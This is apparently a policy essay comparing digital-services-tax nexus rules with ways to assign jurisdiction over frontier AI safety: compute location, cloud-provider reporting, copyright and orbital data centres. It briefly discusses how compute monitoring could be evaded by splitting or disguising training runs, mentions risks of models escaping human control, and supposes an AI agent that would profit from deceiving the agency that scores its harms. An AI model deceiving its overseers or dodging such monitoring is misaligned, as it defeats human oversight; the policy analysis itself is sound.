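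The US State Department says digital services taxes (DSTs) unfairly target American companies and hurt consumers. A government can write a neutrally worded law that affects mainly foreign companies if it chooses the covered services and thresholds carefully. Hebous and colleagues acknowledge that high thresholds can have this effect, and note that some scholars call DSTs "tariff-like" in practice.

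Countries disagree partly about what counts as discrimination. Large American firms dominate search and online advertising, so any tax on the biggest sellers of those services will fall mostly on them. That alone does not show that a government intended to favour its own firms, and there may be few local competitors to favour. The charge of discrimination is more convincing where a tax's threshold exempts a domestic rival that offers the same service.

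The evidence on prices weakens both sides' arguments. If local customers bear most of the cost, a digital services tax does not achieve its supporters' aim of taxing foreign profits. It also takes less from American shareholders than its critics suggest, though American firms can still lose sales.

### Tariff threats

The United States has responded to DSTs by threatening tariffs on unrelated goods. After France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, American officials found that it discriminated against US companies and prepared 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags. They suspended the tariffs before collecting any. In October 2021, France, Austria, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom agreed to withdraw their taxes once Amount A took effect, and the United States dropped its planned tariffs against them. The five countries kept their taxes because Amount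 A never took effect.

The Trump administration revived the threats in February 2025. In August, the president threatened to impose additional tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes and to restrict exports of American chips to them. Chip restrictions would be a serious threat to any country that wants to train or run AI models.

Canada dropped its DST under pressure from the United States. The tax was backdated to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks, and on 29 June the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax. Canada sells about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose from a trade dispute than the tax could raise.

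India also abolished its taxes, called equalisation levies, but it is harder to say why. It ended the levy on online sales on 1 August 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his 2025 threats cannot explain that repeal. It ended the levy on online advertising on 1 April 2025, while it was negotiating with the United States over trade.

The United Kingdom kept its DST, which its May 2025 trade deal with the United States left in place. France, Italy, Spain and Austria also kept theirs. American negotiators have had more success with other countries. Hebous and colleagues describe recent trade agreements in which partners promise not to impose DSTs that discriminate against US companies "in law or in fact". The words "in fact" could cover a tax whose text does not single out US companies.

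### A European levy and more talks at the OECD

In November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed an EU-wide digital services tax (DST) to help fund the EU's 2028–2034 budget. *Digital Services Tax* (Peters, 2026), a press release from the technology trade association CCIA, gives the rate as 3% and the expected revenue as €5.9 billion a year. The tax would apply to firms with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and €50 million in EU revenue from advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. The European Commission had proposed a similar tax in 2018 but shelved it to make way for the OECD talks.

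CCIA calls the levy discriminatory in practice, but also warns that it would apply to many European companies, including retailers and media groups that rely on advertising. If so, the levy would be less discriminatory than CCIA says.

After EU leaders met on 26 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). But a new EU tax needs the agreement of every member state. Kitson lists Spain, Denmark, Italy and France as supporters of digital taxes at national level, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands as reluctant to accept the EU plan. On 2 December Ireland vowed to oppose the tax. Its EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, argued that a tax becomes "self-defeating" if it damages companies' ability to compete and employ people (quoted in Euronews'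 *EU budget talks*, 2026).

Five years after governments accepted Pillar One, the OECD talks have also resumed, with a more modest aim. In May the finance ministers of the G7, which includes the United States, said they expected the talks to produce by the end of the year a "shared understanding" of the problems that the digital economy causes for international tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). In October the members of the Inclusive Framework asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, as Law360 reported in *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

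### The United Nations convention

Many developing countries had concluded by then that the OECD was the wrong place to negotiate, arguing that its reforms neglected their interests. In 2022 the African Group, led by Nigeria, took the subject to the UN General Assembly. Governments are now drafting a framework convention on tax cooperation and two protocols, one of them on cross-border services. The sixth round of negotiations opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026, and the final texts are due in September 2027.

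The United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), an early draft of the convention, recognised a right to tax in every jurisdiction where "markets are located". The services protocol, published in July, turns this idea into detailed rules. According to *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, an analysis from ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, a country could tax automated digital services if the payer, the consumer or the end users were there, or if users generated data there, even if the supplier had no physical presence.

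The definition of automated digital services covers anything supplied over an electronic network with minimal human involvement by the supplier. Its examples include search engines and cloud computing, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation and two early protocols* (2026). A chatbot would almost certainly fit. The definition is broader than most digital services taxes, which would not apply to a developer that sells subscriptions and carries no advertising.

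With so many possible connections, several countries can claim the right to tax the same income. ICTD gives the example of a firm that serves a client in one country, receives payment from another and does the work in a third. Some governments raised this concern in August (Pinner, 2026, *Nations Concerned By Nexus For Service Fees In UN Tax Pact*). ICTD suggests adding thresholds or borrowing from the OECD's detailed Amount A rules on where sales are located.

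The draft leaves the maximum tax rates blank. It also does not settle whether the protocol would override existing treaties, which cover more than 80% of cross-border trade in services. If the protocol did not override them, it would change little overall, although it would affect low-income countries more because their treaties cover only 11% of their service imports. In the main division, described in PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text*, many European countries and China want to choose which of their treaties the protocol changes, while the African Group and India want the core rules to apply to every country that joins.

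Joining the protocol would also restrict countries that already have digital services taxes, because its maximum rates would apply to those taxes. In exchange, the supplier's home country would have to credit the tax against its own, which home countries rarely do now for taxes on remote services.

The United States has left the negotiations and says it will oppose the result. Eight countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, voted against the terms of reference. The United States has no veto this time, but the protocol would bind only the countries that join. If the United States stays out, a market country could not use the protocol to demand that it credit tax paid by an American developer.

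### Article 12B and Country C

The UN tax committee added a simpler version of the same idea, Article 12B, to its model treaty in 2021. The two treaty partners agree on a maximum rate at which a country may tax payments for automated digital services. The supplier can instead choose to pay the ordinary corporate tax on a deemed profit, which is 30% of its local revenue multiplied by its profit margin. If the supplier belongs to a group, the calculation can use the group's margin, so the group cannot avoid the tax by leaving little profit in the company that provides the service.

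In the running case, the developer has $40 million of revenue in Country C and a profit margin of 20%, which gives $8 million. Its deemed profit there would be 30% of that, or $2.4 million. The table assumes a corporate tax rate of 25% and a DST that covers AI subscriptions.

| Rule | Tax due in Country C | Tax due if the developer makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amount A | None, because the developer is too small | None |
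| DST of 3% | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Article 12B, on deemed profit | $600,000 | None |

Country C could introduce the DST on its own, at the risk of tariffs if Country A objects. It could use Article 12B only if Country A agreed to include it in their treaty. Country A has little reason to agree, because it would normally have to credit the tax and would lose revenue from a developer it can already tax in full.

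## How far does the comparison between taxing a firm and regulating its AI hold?

Country C has much the same problem whether it wants to tax the developer's profit or make the developer test its model, because the developer's users are in the country and nearly everything else is abroad. But a safety duty has to take effect earlier than a tax, often applies to the whole model, and may protect people who have never used the model.

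### What carries over

A firm can sell access to an AI model throughout a country without having staff or premises there, just as it can sell advertising. It can also move computing work and model weights abroad at least as easily as an online shop can move its server. In both tax and AI regulation, a firm can easily avoid a rule that depends on where its servers are.

A few very large firms also dominate both fields, and legislators use thresholds to spare small ones. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes the thresholds in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations, and it adds duties for those that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations.

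The developer in the running case has $900 million in revenue, so it counts as large under California's definition but is far too small for Amount A to apply. Revenue is a sensible threshold for a tax because it indicates how much there is to collect. It is a worse guide to danger, since a company with few customers can still train a powerful model. Compute is a better but still rough guide to how dangerous a model may be.

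The split between home and market countries also exists in AI. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) notes that only a few countries can develop frontier models, while most need to adapt models from elsewhere. The tax talks had a similar imbalance, and the United States used its position to protect its companies. It could do the same in response to foreign safety rules.

### Dividing a profit and dividing a duty

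Governments can divide a profit in any proportion they agree on, and a home country can credit a firm for tax paid abroad, but they cannot divide a duty to secure a model's weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the worst-protected copy determines how safe the model is for everyone. They also cannot divide a duty to test a model before training ends, because every country gets the product of the same training run.

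These duties are indivisible, meaning that a developer cannot comply in one country and behave differently elsewhere. A developer that complies for one country has in effect complied for all of them.

When a duty is indivisible, the strictest rule that the developer accepts applies everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar point about products in general. As *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains, a firm may find it so expensive to supply the EU separately from other markets that it follows the EU standard worldwide. For AI, the expense depends largely on how early in production the developer must make a change. It can cheaply add a notice to a chatbot in one country, but if a country demands different training data, the developer may need a second training run.

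A developer can also leave the market. *AI regulation*, an article on how companies respond to new rules, includes exit as a possible outcome, along with compliance and evasion. In the running case, the developer makes $8 million of profit a year from Country C, so it would do better to leave if the country required security measures that cost much more than that. A tax authority loses little when a firm with no sales in the country owes it nothing. A safety regulator may be worse off, because the country loses the service but a thief could still steal the weights and use the model against it. The EU and the United States are much larger markets, so a developer would accept far higher costs to stay in them.

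One advantage of indivisibility is that overlapping duties do not add up as taxes do. If two countries each tax the same profit at 25% and neither gives credit for the other's tax, the developer loses half of it. But if one country requires protection against criminals and another against both criminals and foreign spies, the developer can satisfy both by meeting the second standard. Governments also have less to fight over, because a developer that secures its weights for one country has secured them for all, whereas a tax on profit in one country leaves less for the others. But this may also tempt each government to leave regulation to someone else.

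This works only if the rules are compatible, and at present they mostly are. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules, proposals and voluntary commitments for frontier AI. Under all nine, developers are to assess risks, reduce them and publish a safety framework explaining how they will do so.

The difficult cases arise when one country forbids what another requires. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The EU's AI Office can ask developers for access to a model to evaluate it, and its European officials would have been foreign nationals under the American order. A developer facing both demands could not have met both, and there is no equivalent of a tax credit to resolve the conflict.

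### Duties that can differ between countries

A developer can meet many duties about how a model treats its users in some countries without doing so everywhere. In January 2026, after a backlash over sexualised images of women and children, Elon Musk's company xAI restricted its chatbot Grok. The company said in a statement quoted by DW that it would block images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A developer can likewise check users' ages, or switch off a feature, only in the countries that require it.

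Developers do not always carry out these measures well. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that xAI also said only paying subscribers could now create or edit images. The Associated Press found the next morning that free users could still edit them. This casts doubt on xAI's implementation, but not on whether different countries can have different rules.

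The developer also has to know which users a rule covers. The American order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Americans could still use the models under the order, but Anthropic switched them off for every customer on the evening it received the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says only that this was necessary "to ensure compliance". Most likely, the company could not quickly tell which customers were American.

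Anthropic restored access less than three weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Location is easier to check because an internet address usually reveals the user's country, although users can disguise their location.

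A developer could technically apply some safeguards in only some countries, but they would lose most of their value. If a model refuses to help build a biological weapon in one country but agrees in another, an attacker can use it in the second country and release the weapon in the first. OpenAI's policy lets a model's language and tone vary between countries and allows omissions that local law requires, but its ban on helping with severe harms, such as weapons of mass destruction, applies everywhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says that local versions should not override its more important principles unless the law requires it.

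| Duty | Can it differ between countries? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | No | A thief needs only one copy |
| Evaluation before release | Only in part | The results concern the whole model, but the release date can vary |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Each authority can set its own form and deadline |
| Behaviour towards users | Usually | The developer can change the service by location, but safeguards against serious misuse need to apply everywhere |

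Evaluation before release is the hardest of these duties to classify. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. A developer could delay the European release for that long and launch elsewhere at once. The delay would protect European users from the untested model, but a criminal in another country could already use it to attack a European hospital. But an evaluation's findings are useful everywhere. CSIS reports that a newly approved Illinois law requires developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, while California leaves this optional. A developer that pays for an evaluation to satisfy Illinois can show the same results to California.

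Incident reports are much easier to vary between jurisdictions. If someone steals a model's weights, a developer that has signed the EU code must report it within five days. Kodama and Chen list the theft as reportable in California only if it leads to death or injury, and the developer then has fifteen days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, on a standard of "reasonable belief", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). These differences add paperwork, but the developer can use one monitoring system and send each authority the report it requires.

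### Late payments and distant victims

A government can collect a tax years late without losing much, as France did when Google settled in 2019 over advertising it had sold years before. A safety duty does little good if the developer complies only after an accident. A fine cannot recover stolen weights, and Kodama and Chen put California's maximum fine at $1 million per violation, about 0.1% of yearly revenue for the developer in the running case. Curl and Rozenshtein treat the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as a basic question in designing any AI law. For catastrophic risks, the law has to rely mainly on prevention.

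Nexus rules based on significant economic presence (SEP) depend on revenue or users, which a new model does not have on the day its training ends and may never have if the developer uses it only internally. A legislature can still regulate such models. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

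Tax rules also depend on where a firm earns its money, but an AI model may cause damage somewhere else. The California and EU rules require developers to assess risks that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. A disease or a computer virus can spread to a country where nobody uses the model that helped create it. A formula like Amount A, which divides profit according to sales, would give that country nothing. If governments divided authority over AI safety in the same way, the country would have none, even if its hospitals were the easiest to attack.

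### The five tests

These similarities and differences suggest five tests for any AI nexus rule. The second, third and fourth come from the tax experience, and the first and last come mainly from the ways safety differs from tax.

1. Does the rule bind in time? It should apply before the step that creates the danger, which may be the end of training, the release of the model or its first use inside the company.
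2. Is it costly to avoid? Firms escaped the permanent establishment rule by serving customers from abroad, and Google's Irish company escaped it by approving French orders itself. A developer will tend to avoid a rule if moving the thing it depends on costs less than complying.
3. How many countries can claim jurisdiction? Under the UN's draft protocol on services, the countries of the payer, the consumer and the user could all tax the same income. With AI, a large number of claims matters less when the rules are compatible, but each additional country could issue an order that contradicts the others.
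4. Can those countries enforce the rule? Canada announced that it would repeal its digital services tax after the United States broke off trade talks. A regulator needs something that the developer wants to keep, and must be able to withstand pressure from the developer's home country.
5. Do the people at risk have a say? Developing countries took the tax negotiations to the UN because they thought the OECD neglected their interests. The problem is greater for AI, because the people at risk may include those in countries with no users at all. Their governments could have a vote on the rules, or at least a right to see safety reports.

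Improving a rule on one test can make it worse on another. If every country where a model could cause harm is allowed to regulate it, everyone at risk has a government with a say, but the developer could receive nearly two hundred sets of orders.

### Using a tax to regulate AI

Some tax scholars would use a tax itself as the safety rule. In *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) propose taxing the income of AI systems at a rate that rises with the harm the systems do. They define an autonomous system as one that learns from experience and whose actions neither its programmers nor its owner can dictate or predict, a definition that includes ChatGPT.

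Under the proposal, the law would treat such a system as a legal person, as it already treats a company. The owner would be liable for everything the system did, even without fault, unless it put the system into a separate company with no other assets. Most owners would therefore do so, which would help separate the system's income from the rest of the business. The owner would measure the harm, for example by estimating how often the system makes false statements, and the tax authority would then audit the result. If the tax worked perfectly, it would stop the harm and so raise no money.

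Users' countries would collect the tax, and could use the detailed rules for locating users that the OECD wrote for Amount A. Avi-Yonah and colleagues reject the usual connections to a country because an AI system has no location of its own and its servers can be anywhere. They also argue that the limits in existing treaties would not apply to a new tax. Treaty partners might disagree, since tax treaties generally cover taxes on income, including similar ones introduced later.

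The proposal suits small, frequent harms. Its two worked examples are defamation and copyright infringement, where victims now have to sue individually and most cannot afford to. A tax based on statistics would give the developer a reason to reduce the total harm without anyone having to prove an individual case. The tax can also be divided by country, so each country could set its own rates.

The tax would give a developer with low profits little reason to change. Suppose Country C taxed the $8 million of local profit in the running case at 10% for a safe model and 40% for a harmful one. The developer could save $2.4 million a year by making a harmful model safe. But a developer that made a loss, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, would owe nothing at either rate. The owner could also charge the AI's separate company high fees for chips and staff, leaving it little profit to tax. This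 is a version of the attribution problem that weakened SEP.

In an interview with Michigan Law, Avi-Yonah said he worried most about who would set the harm scores and would prefer an outside agency to the tax authority. He also suggested giving an AI agent a bank account and telling it to earn as much as it lawfully could, so that the agent itself would have an incentive to avoid harm and pay less tax. But the agent would benefit just as much from an undeserved lower score, so the agency would have to be hard to deceive.

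The tax would do much less about catastrophes. A model could have an excellent score until the day it caused a disaster, and an unreleased model would have no users whose country could tax it. A government could instead base the rate on precautions such as strong security, but a developer could still decide that paying was cheaper. Avi-Yonah and colleagues present the tax as a supplement to other measures, and they leave out future systems with general human-level intelligence. One part of the plan could even make it harder for victims of a catastrophe to get compensation, because they might have nobody to collect it from if the system belonged to a company with no other assets.

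## Can the location of the compute decide who regulates?

Under a nexus rule based on compute, the country where a data centre is located would regulate the models that developers train or run there. In the running case, that is Country B. Tax law similarly lets a server count as a permanent establishment, but a firm can escape this rule by moving the server. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is much harder to move, so a compute rule might work better for AI than the server rule has for tax.

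### What a host country can see

Compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Officials can detect a large training run because it needs a building and a lot of electricity. They can also deny chips to a company they distrust and count the operations that a run uses.

Electricity meters already show how much power a site draws, and infrared cameras can find an undeclared data centre by its heat. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. The company that runs the machines has better information. In one set of tests, software that monitored power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically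 tested such software against a customer who disguises the work.

The host country can also act during training, when a market country has no users on which to base a claim to regulate, and even if the developer never intends to release the model. Its inspectors can enter the building without asking another government, and its courts can order the operator to stop the machines.

A regulator can learn much less from the machines about what the model can do. An official who knows that a run has passed 10^26 operations still does not know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Even the operation count usually comes from the developer. Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that companies report, without an independent technical check.

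### Training stays in one place, but inference moves

The developer in the running case used 3×10^26 operations to train its model. A US reporting rule, since revoked, covered computing clusters with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that top speed, running at 40% of it, would take about 87 days to train the model. A cluster ten times as fast would take about nine days, although developers have generally used faster clusters for larger runs.

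The chips in a cluster exchange results constantly during training, so developers normally keep them close together. A developer can save its progress and continue elsewhere, but only if another cluster of similar size is free. For some weeks or months, therefore, a developer cannot easily escape the host country's orders by moving.

Inference is much easier to move than training, because each request takes seconds or minutes and does not depend on the others. If a country orders local servers shut down, a developer with copies of its weights abroad can serve the same users from there moments later.

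Cloud companies now sell controls over this routing. Microsoft lets business customers choose whether their requests may run anywhere in the world, only within a zone such as the EU, or only in one region. Amazon offers a similar choice, and Anthropic charges 10% more to keep inference on its newer models inside the United States. Customers buy these options largely to comply with rules on where their data may go.

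The controls show that a government could require inference to stay in the country, at least for its own agencies or hospitals, which would put the servers within reach of its inspectors. But the same controls let a company move inference out of a country whose rules it dislikes. The government would also depend on the provider's records to know where each request ran and which model answered it.

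Existing laws barely address inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to regulate the use of models, reports that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the revoked US order apply only to training. Yet a developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many answers. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses enough compute for inference. That model would fall below both the American and the European thresholds, and regulators in the country where it was trained might never learn of it.

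### Who runs the data centres?

A company from one country can run a data centre in another. Richardson and colleagues, in a study led by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to measure how often this happens outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched by hand. They took their data from the news articles, government announcements and industry reports they found, reviewed all of it manually, and stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024.

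The study found 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. Companies counted as operators if they ran a data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if they only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% |
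| Local companies in other countries | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | Under 1% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies thus run a fairly small number of very expensive projects. Their share is even higher among projects reported to involve AI, at 27% of projects and 56% of investment.

The researchers used investment as a proxy for compute because few projects publish how many chips they have. The proxy is rough because large buyers get discounts, construction costs more in some countries than in others, and many projects had not published an investment figure. The list also covers projects announced over more than a decade, during which the amount of computing a dollar buys rose enormously.

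The missing operators are a bigger problem. Some of these projects were only plans and may not have chosen an operator yet. Leaving out investment with no known operator raises the American share from 48% to about 75%. But China publishes little about its data centres, so the list probably understates how much Chinese companies operate. The wording of the search may also have favoured projects that large cloud companies had publicised.

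Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the share over which the US government has a possible claim, through either territory or the operator's nationality, to about 76%. Using the 75% figure instead brings it to almost 90%. Both totals are rough and the data are now two years old, but unless the missing information is very one-sided, no other government has a comparable reach.

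### Two governments and one data centre

Many data centres have foreign operators, so a rule based on the location of compute often gives two countries a claim to regulate, the host country because the data centre is on its territory and the operator's home country because the operator is one of its companies. The United States and China already have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

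The host country can send inspectors or seize the machines, while the operator's home country can fine the parent company and give orders to its directors. If Country B orders the operator to open its records and Country D forbids it, the operator would have to break one country's law to obey the other's. It would probably obey Country D if most of its business is there. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate such claims with host countries.

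This matters to governments that build data centres at home to depend less on others. Richardson and colleagues put foreign companies' share of investment at about 53%, but that figure includes Chinese companies' projects inside China. Without those projects, the share is about 49%, still far more than the share known to have local operators.

Some of the same foreign companies now market their products as a way for governments to gain independence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how technology companies offer governments "sovereign" clouds, language models and "AI factories", and warns that the sellers may end up deciding what sovereignty means. It compares these contracts with twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, which gave Western companies exclusive rights to land and control of production on the host governments'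 territory.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison, including that oil can be produced only where it is found. An AI host is therefore in a weaker position than an oil-producing country. Oil-producing countries could eventually nationalise their oilfields, and the companies could not take the oil elsewhere. A host that seized a data centre would get the chips, but the developer could keep copies of its weights abroad and train its next model in another country.

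### Regulating through cloud providers

The company that runs a data centre could also do some of the regulator's work. Banks already check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering, and airlines check the identities of their passengers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for compute providers in frontier AI. Providers would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, verify what customers told the government, and cut off those that broke the rules.

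Providers already have much of the information they would need for this, because they bill customers for chips and time. From billing and basic technical data, they could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model and estimate the number of operations. Without seeing the customer's code and data, they could not tell what data it used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses secure hardware to prove facts about a program without revealing its contents, will eventually let providers verify such details.

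Under one proposal that Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the authorities when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold. On the 87-day cluster, the example run would reach a tenth of the 10^26 threshold after about three days and the full threshold after 29. From that point, the government would have 58 days to ask questions before training ended.

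The United States began to build such a system in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The order called for reports on large computing clusters and for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that this kind of reporting is feasible, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to evade them.

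The proposal works best when the provider and the developer are independent, but often they are not. Some developers own their data centres, and others partner closely with a cloud company that profits from their success. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own machines, which would leave the company checking itself.

Customers could also split a large job among several providers so that no provider sees all of it. Inference is even harder to check, because a provider would have to examine millions of small, automated requests instead of a few huge contracts, which would put users' privacy at greater risk. Heim and colleagues warn that unless many countries join the scheme, developers will move to places with weaker oversight.

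### The place of training in copyright law

Copyright law already treats AI training differently depending on where it happens. Developers copy huge amounts of text and images to train models, and a country's copyright law normally covers only copying done there. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) describes the resulting loophole, in which a developer can train a model in a country that allows the copying, then sell it in countries where the same training would have been illegal.

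The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the United Kingdom over its image generator. Stability argued that training the model could not have infringed British copyright because the computers were outside the country. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial in 2025 because it lacked evidence that any of the training had taken place in the UK.

Getty also argued that Stability had in effect imported an infringing copy by making the model available to British users. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, though it later gave Getty permission to appeal that ruling. Stability had its head office in the UK and offered its product there, but could defeat the claim about training only because its computers were abroad. A safety law could avoid this result by covering the country's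 own companies wherever they train their models.

The EU has tried to stop developers from avoiding its copyright rules by training models elsewhere. Its AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' right to opt out of having their works used for training. An explanatory passage in the Act says this requirement applies wherever the model was trained. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules until August 2026, so the approach is still largely untested.

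Rättzén questions whether the EU's approach respects other countries' authority over what happens in their territory. If more countries adopt it, as Brazil has indicated it will, a developer could face several conflicting copyright laws for one training run. Rättzén suggests an international agreement modelled on patent law, where treaties settled how far a country can act against imported goods made abroad with a patented process.

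A safety law could use the same idea and let a market country reject a model because of how the developer trained it. The country's basis for regulating would then be the sale of the model, so the law would not reach a model that the developer never released.

### Moving or splitting a training run

A developer that dislikes the rules in one host country can train its next model in another. Moving is easy if the developer can rent a large enough cluster there, but slow if someone has to build one first. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar setbacks for 12% of the projects on their list, and for 30% of those in Malaysia and Pakistan. In every AI project where they could identify the chips, the designs were American, so the United States could also put pressure on a lenient host.

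Even so, a developer may be able to get lighter rules just by threatening to leave. A host country gains investment from a data centre, while most of the people a dangerous model could harm live elsewhere. Its government therefore has a reason to offer light rules, much as some countries offer low taxes. OpenAI told the US patent office that copyright barriers could drive innovation to countries with looser rules. As of 2024, Rättzén had not seen any developer move its training for that reason.

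A developer could also split one training run among several countries. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in more than one data centre in 2023, using its own fast network. Slower connections need a different method: each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents.

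Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6×10^22 operations, estimated by a standard rule of thumb, or roughly 1/1,700 of the 10^26 threshold. It shows that training across borders works, but not that a developer could train a frontier model this way at a reasonable cost. A company with its own fast links between large data centres would have a much better chance of doing so than volunteers on the public internet.

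Whether a developer can escape a law by splitting a training run depends on which operations the law counts. If the developer in the running case divided its 3×10^26 operations equally among four countries, each would host 7.5×10^25. A law with a threshold of 10^26 that counted only local operations would not cover the model in any of them. California's law avoids this problem by counting all the operations used to train a model, wherever the computers are. But a host country that sees only its own quarter still has to learn about the rest, and Ansari notes that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several providers.

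Splitting also increases the number of countries with a claim. In the *Lotus* case, France and Turkey both had jurisdiction over a collision whose two halves were inseparable, and four hosts could make the same argument about one training run. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation might therefore prefer a single lenient host.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies plan to put data centres in space, where no country has territory. In late 2025 the American start-up Starcloud trained a tiny language model on a single Nvidia chip in orbit. Google sent its own AI chips into orbit as a first test in the autumn of 2026, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Could AI data centers run in space?*

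SpaceX has the largest plan for orbital data centres. It applied to the FCC, which licenses American satellites, on 30 January 2026, according to the agency's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved up to one million satellites on 25 November. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) describes this as the first US authorisation for a network designed to process data in orbit, and says the licence requires SpaceX to deploy all the satellites by 2040. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes that questions remain about whether the plan is technically feasible.

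On 1 December Nvidia unveiled the computer meant for these satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). It has 72 AI chips, and the first launch is due in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*). If each chip completes 5×10^15 useful operations per second, one such computer would need about 26 years for the training run in the running case. A hundred could finish in a little over three months, but only if they could exchange data fast enough between satellites, which nobody has shown at that scale. Inference is a more likely early use because a satellite could answer a request by itself.

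A developer that moved its computing to orbit would still be subject to national law. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has a satellite on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, much as a flag state does over a ship. Article VI also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. The United States licensed SpaceX's network, so it would normally be the state of registry. An American developer that moved its computing from Country B to these satellites would leave Country B's jurisdiction and come more firmly under US jurisdiction.

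A developer might look for a more lenient registry, as shipowners do, but its choice is limited because only a launching state may register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite or pays for the launch, or whose territory or launch site the rocket uses. It is also liable for damage the satellite causes, which gives it some reason to be careful. States wrote these rules with falling debris and collisions in mind, and it is doubtful whether they cover a cyberattack by a model running on the satellite. *Space AI* (2025) points out that it may seem unfair to hold the launching state liable if the real cause was an AI system from a manufacturer in another country.

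A network with satellites from several countries would be harder to regulate. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) describes data that start in one country, pass through satellites registered in others and reach a user elsewhere. It proposes that the software that assigns work to satellites should account for each country's legal limits and keep a record that nobody can secretly alter. Inspectors could not easily visit the machines to check that record. The state of registry would have to rely on its power over the operator, the ground stations and future launches.

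### Country B and the five tests

In the running case, Country B has the strongest position before and during the training run. It could block the run until the developer had protected the weights against theft, and stop it if the developer broke its promises.

| Test | Rule based on the training site | Rule based on the inference site |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind in time? | Yes, if the duties start before or during training | Before use, but after training has ended |
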